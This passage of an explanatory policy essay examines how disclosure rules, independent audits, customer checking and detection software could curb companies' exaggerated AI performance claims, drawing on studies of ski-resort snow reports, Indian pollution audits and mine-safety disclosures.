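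A strong objection to disclosure rules is that they produce boilerplate. If regulators ask only for a discussion of AI risk, lawyers will write a paragraph that suits any company. Evidence on ordinary risk disclosures suggests that specific details are useful. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured how often companies' risk sections used names, numbers, dates and other particulars. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk sections, and analysts were better able to assess those companies' risks.

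Reporting rules can also let a company say nothing about the relevant product. *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Dragons* (2021), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, argues that 10-K rules allow large technology companies to reveal little about products they give away, because companies report results for broad business segments. A company that bundles an AI assistant with other software could likewise report only the results of the whole segment, and investors then couldn't compare what managers say about the assistant with how many people use it.

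In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended requiring companies to define what they mean by "artificial intelligence" and to say how, if at all, their boards oversee its use. Companies would also report separately on how AI affects their internal operations and their customers, where those effects are material. The committee noted that only 15% of S&P 500 companies disclosed anything about board oversight of AI.

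The definition may be the most useful part for catching false claims. If a listed company in Presto's position had to define its "AI" and say whether people helped with orders, it could no longer rely on investors to assume the system was automatic. A specific answer would also be easier to prove false than a vague boast. But the proposal would not require error rates or test results, and it would not cover private companies such as Nate. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, was skeptical of adding special rules for AI, since existing rules already require companies to disclose material information.

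### Cost and trade secrets

The cost objection is stronger for small companies. Suppose a disclosure team costs $2 million a year. That is 0.4% of revenue for a developer at SB 53's $500 million threshold, but 20% for a start-up with $10 million in sales. The threshold spares start-ups this expense, but most of the companies the FTC and SEC have caught making false AI claims are small. A cheaper rule could require any company that advertises a performance figure to publish how it measured it. An honest company should already have that information under the FTC's substantiation rule, so the added cost would be small.

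SB 53 lets a developer redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The attorney general could therefore check a suspicious redaction later, but a competitor or journalist could not.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, especially when the information is about speeding up a technology that may be dangerous, but the redactions mean that readers must trust METR for much of its conclusion.

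An outside evaluator can solve part of this problem by reading the secrets and publishing only its judgment, provided the company cannot control that judgment. METR could share its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions. For a separate review in October, Anthropic had the right to veto publication, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But a company has much more reason to veto a damaging review, and readers would not learn that it had done so.

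## Snow reports, pollution audits and the effect of cheap checking

A company has less reason to lie about something its customers can easily check. Customers can't easily check most AI claims, so the best evidence on what happens when checking becomes easier or more honest comes from ski resorts, factories and mines.

### More snow at weekends

Most mornings, ski resorts report how much snow has fallen in the past 24 hours, and skiers use these reports to decide where to go. An employee typically measures the snow and passes the figure to the marketing department.

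Zinman and Zitzewitz (2016), in *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?*, collected 56,402 snowfall reports from 437 ski resorts in the United States and Canada between 2004 and 2008. They compared the reports with readings from nearby weather stations at similar elevations and with a National Weather Service model that estimates snowfall across the continental United States. Where all three figures existed, average daily snowfall was 1.40 inches in the resorts' reports, 1.22 in the model and 1.08 at the stations.

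An honest resort could still report more snow than the government, because developers build where snow is deepest and the model can miss a mountain's local weather. Zinman and Zitzewitz therefore also compared each resort with itself. Many people choose where to ski at weekends, so an exaggeration attracts more customers then, but snow is about as likely to fall on a Wednesday as on a Saturday. Their basic equation is

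reported snow = β × weekend + week effect + resort effect + error

"Weekend" equals 1 on Saturdays and Sundays and 0 on other days. The week and resort effects remove differences between snowy and dry weeks and between snowy and dry resorts, so β measures the extra snow that the same resort reports at weekends. The estimate was 0.24 inches, or about 22%. The government model showed a weekend increase of only 0.07 inches, small enough to be due to chance. Controlling for the model's figures lowered β to roughly 0.18 inches, on the edge of statistical significance.

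Most resorts seem to have reported honestly, while perhaps 10% to 15% added half an inch or more to their weekend snow reports. Resorts with expert slopes, whose customers probably care most about fresh snow, exaggerated more, and those that offered a money-back guarantee exaggerated less. Honest resorts may be more willing to offer guarantees, but a guarantee also makes lying expensive without any regulator, because a disappointed skier can ask for a refund after one run. An AI vendor could similarly promise to refund its fee if its software resolved fewer than 90% of queries, a promise it could not afford if it knew the true figure was 50%.

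### Reports from the chairlift

Skiers discover a false snow report within hours and can go elsewhere next time, yet resorts kept exaggerating. Skiers may have learned to allow for the exaggeration. In Zinman and Zitzewitz's 2012 draft of *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?*, an extra inch of reported snow brought more local visitors to a resort's website on weekdays but not at weekends. If resorts gained so little from exaggerating, a small additional deterrent might stop them.

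In January 2009, SkiReport.com, a website that collected resorts' snow reports, added a feature to its iPhone app that let skiers post conditions from the slopes. That March, one skier wrote that Jackson Hole had received closer to zero inches of snow than 15. If such posts discouraged resorts from exaggerating, exaggeration should have fallen most where phones worked well. The 2012 draft estimated that weekend exaggeration fell by 0.22 to 0.27 inches more at resorts with good reception than at others, enough to eliminate it.

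The published study treats this result more cautiously, moving it to a postscript and calling it "merely suggestive", because resorts with good reception may differ in other ways and other technology, such as slopeside webcams, may have arrived at the same time. In one estimate in Zinman and Zitzewitz's *Online Appendix for "Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?"*, the weekend gap grew by about 0.21 inches at resorts with poor reception and barely changed at resorts with good reception. This is another reason for caution, because the phones explain the difference only if the gap would otherwise have grown everywhere that season.

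If the effect is real, it happened without a fine or a lawsuit. The app made exposure more likely, which raised the expected loss of reputation.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Customers cannot measure a factory's pollution, so governments often rely on auditors. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports, but it rarely had reliable evidence against them. A proper audit of a typical plant cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out, but plants paid about 24,000 on average, so auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

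In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative system with the regulator's help. They studied 473 plants over two years and randomly assigned about half of them to the new system.

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
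| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineers re-measured 20% of readings without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | 35,000 to 52,500 rupees in the second year, depending on accuracy |

The researchers also sent engineers to re-measure pollution at a sample of plants audited under the existing system. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59%. The auditors had reported 73% of readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the engineers found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

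The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so the new system did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audit, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants under the old one. A few extremely dirty plants influence that figure, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them remained above the limit.

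The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when they found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate audits therefore gave the dirtiest plants much more to fear than the others. Independent tests of AI products may likewise change little if the agency that receives the results settles without requiring payment, unless customers also see the results and leave.

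The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment, re-checking and accuracy pay as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not test it on a separate group. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Re-checks give an auditor little reason to be honest if a plant can still replace an honest auditor with a lenient one, and an auditor can collect a higher fee without doing the measurements if nobody checks. A law that copied only central payment might achieve much less.

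Becker's calculation applies to auditors too. Suppose an AI vendor secretly offers an evaluator $30,000 for a flattering report, and a regulator re-tests 20% of reports, which always exposes a false one. On average, the evaluator gains by accepting if exposure would cost it less than $150,000 in penalties and lost work. The regulator chooses the re-test rate, and 20% is well above the roughly 1% to 12% chance that a false AI claim ends in a sanction.

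Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, mainly from cleaner air and water. Money raised for the study paid the auditors, so a permanent scheme would need another source, such as an equal fee from every plant. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might learn to collude with the engineers who checked them.

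### Mine-safety records in financial reports

A fact that is already public can have more effect if a company must put it where investors will read it. The Dodd-Frank Act requires mine owners that report to the SEC to include safety violations and deaths in their regular financial reports. They must also file a separate notice when they receive certain serious safety orders, according to the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011). The federal mine-safety agency already published these records on its website.

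*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC. After the rule began, safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, an article from the university where three of the researchers worked. Labor productivity also fell, by 0.9%.

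Mine operators report injuries themselves, so some of that decline could come from reporting fewer of them. But government inspectors issue the citations, which fell by nearly as much. Investors also seem to have noticed the filings. The typical share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse when a company disclosed a safety problem in a notice to investors as well as on the agency's website. Mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much when companies reported dangerous conditions this way.

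A failed AI test might similarly get more attention in an annual report than in a long technical document on a developer's website. But many of the mine records came from government inspections. Moving a vendor's own 90% figure into its annual report would increase the legal risk of lying, but nobody would have verified it.

The rule also covers only companies that report to the SEC, and the study examined 151 of them. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, argues that this coverage is too narrow to make mining safe, and that using securities law for social goals stretches the idea of what is material to investors. The objection about coverage would apply equally to a similar rule for AI, but the one about materiality is weaker for a vendor whose value depends on what its AI can do, because investors care about that.

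### Why AI is harder to check than snow

AI developers usually choose their own outside evaluators, as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors, and Anthropic could have vetoed one of METR's reviews. A regulator could instead assign evaluators from an approved list, pay them from a levy on developers and re-test a sample of their results. It could not copy the Gujarat system exactly, because few organizations can evaluate the most advanced models and each needs time to learn how a system works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial auditing, where changing auditors every year would mean repeating that learning.

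An evaluator also needs to test what customers buy. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls that day, so the engineers arrived unannounced. A vendor could similarly give an evaluator a more expensive model than customers get, or let the software run longer on each answer. An evaluator who buys the product through an ordinary customer account can avoid most of this.

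Even an honest vendor's test can quickly go out of date. Juneja and Sane (2026), writing about financial regulation, contrast AI with the simple scorecards that banks used to judge borrowers. A scorecard had a short list of factors that supervisors could understand, and neither the list nor the weights changed for some time. Companies often rent AI models from others, and those models change continuously and can give different answers to the same question. If a supplier updates the model behind a customer service system a week after the test, the advertised 90% may no longer be true. A performance claim should therefore state which version was tested and when, and the vendor should retest after a substantial change.

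Buyers can expose a large exaggeration with few tests. If a system really resolves 90% of queries, the chance that it resolves ten or fewer of 20 random queries is below one in 100,000. A system that resolves half would do that badly more than half the time. Smaller exaggerations take more tests to detect, and a buyer needs roughly a thousand queries to measure a rate near 97% to within one percentage point.

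Publishing the test questions would make the test easier to repeat, but a vendor could then train its system on them. Publishing the method and letting each buyer use new questions of the same kind is safer. Some software licences forbid customers from publishing benchmark results. Banning those terms would do little harm to honest vendors and would let business customers share what they find, as skiers did with their phones.

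Snowfall is also easier to define than a "resolved" query. Skiers who measure it will roughly agree on its depth, but a vendor and a customer may disagree about whether the software resolved a query.

| Claim | Who can check it | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen inches of snow fell overnight | Any skier | A look at the slopes |
| The software resolves 90% of queries | A business customer | A random sample and an agreed meaning of "resolved" |
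| Its legal summaries contain no serious errors | A lawyer | The original documents and hours of reading |
| Outside experts test every model before release | Employees and the experts | Internal records |

Some ski resorts exaggerated their snow reports even though skiers could see the snow that morning. AI vendors have more opportunity to exaggerate when errors take longer to appear. Someone who uses AI to summarize a contract, for example, may not discover until a dispute years later that the summary left out a clause.

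### Software that looks for false claims

Regulators could use AI to search for suspicious claims. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) presents a system that extracts AI claims from the reports of Chinese listed companies. The system looks for images and video that support or contradict each claim, and compares it with the company's patents, job advertisements, research spending and purchases of computing equipment.

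The system was trained and tested on data from 4,892 companies. It scored 0.882 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases found. In a trial with 14 regulatory analysts, its evidence reports cut review time per case by 43% and helped the analysts identify 28% more true cases.

The 0.882 is probably too high as a measure of how well the system detects lies. To label the data, Wen and Guo first selected companies that talked about AI much more than their peers and invested much less. The detector also uses information on investment, so part of its success may come from reproducing that rule. Experts reviewed 8,000 examples, and the labels captured 91.3% of company-quarters in which China's securities regulator had confirmed AI-related disclosure violations. That is better evidence than the rule alone, though the regulator's cases leave out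 any false claims it missed.

Even an accurate detector can flag more reports than an agency can review. Suppose 500 of 10,000 company reports contain a false AI claim, and staff have time to review only 200 of the flagged reports, chosen at random.

| False claims flagged | Honest reports wrongly flagged | Total flags | False claims found in 200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 925 | About 97 |
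| 99% | 5% | 970 | About 102 |
| 90% | 1% | 545 | About 165 |

Flagging nearly every false claim would help the staff find only five more, while wrongly flagging fewer honest companies would help them find 68 more. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) similarly argue in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* that when people have limited time to review what software flags, the rate of false alarms matters as much as the intensity of detection.

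In their model, a sanctioned company can also stop, or pay to change its conduct enough that the regulator has to detect the violation again. When the law limits the size of sanctions, the company either complies from the start, breaks the rules until the regulator first catches it, or keeps redesigning the violation indefinitely. Better monitoring can end the redesigning, but only if the regulator invests enough. With a smaller investment, the regulator catches more violations without reducing the total harm.

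For example, suppose a false claim earns a vendor $100,000 a month. Each time the agency catches it, the vendor pays a $200,000 fine and can then spend $100,000 on a new version of the claim, which the agency must investigate from the beginning. The new version is profitable if it goes uncaught for more than three months. If software cuts the time to catch it from twelve months to six, the agency handles twice as many cases a year while the vendor goes on misleading customers. Cutting it to two and a half months would make another version unprofitable, and the vendor would stop after its first fine.

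The vendor can use AI too. If AI reduced the cost of a new version to $10,000, the vendor would break even after 2.1 months, so two and a half months would no longer be fast enough. Jin and colleagues likewise find that the regulator must invest more when companies can use AI to redesign their violations cheaply. Such redesign would be easier under an order that covers only the exact wording of a claim than under a duty to keep evidence for every performance claim.

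*Dynamic Monitoring* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) presents a more hopeful model, in which the authority keeps monitoring because it wants to gather data, and this persistence lowers the rate of violations. For AI claims, this suggests that an inspection that leads to no case could still be worthwhile if the agency learns from it where to look next. But the agency needs enough staff to learn from what it collects.

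Having a person review every flag is not a complete safeguard. ACUS (2024), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States on AI in regulatory enforcement, warns that human review of automated decisions "is not always meaningful". An official with hundreds of flags to clear may accept the software's judgment without checking it, which could lead to investigations of honest companies.

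Regulators also need evidence beyond a suspicious score. For *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, Rossi and Parkin (2026) interviewed nine people who worked in or alongside European regulators on deceptive website designs, such as subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The interviewees could pursue comparatively few cases and needed solid evidence that a company had broken a particular legal rule. They also needed to be able to explain how they had obtained it, which many tools built by academics do not allow.

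The sample is small and the subject was not AI claims. But the same problem would arise with a tool that reports only that a company talks about AI more than it invests in it, because that gap does not show that any particular claim broke the law. Rossi and Parkin suggest that software could help with other parts of an investigation, such as collecting data in a traceable way. For a claim like Workado's 98%, a program could save a dated copy of the advertisement, run the detector on new samples of text every month and keep the results for the agency's lawyers.
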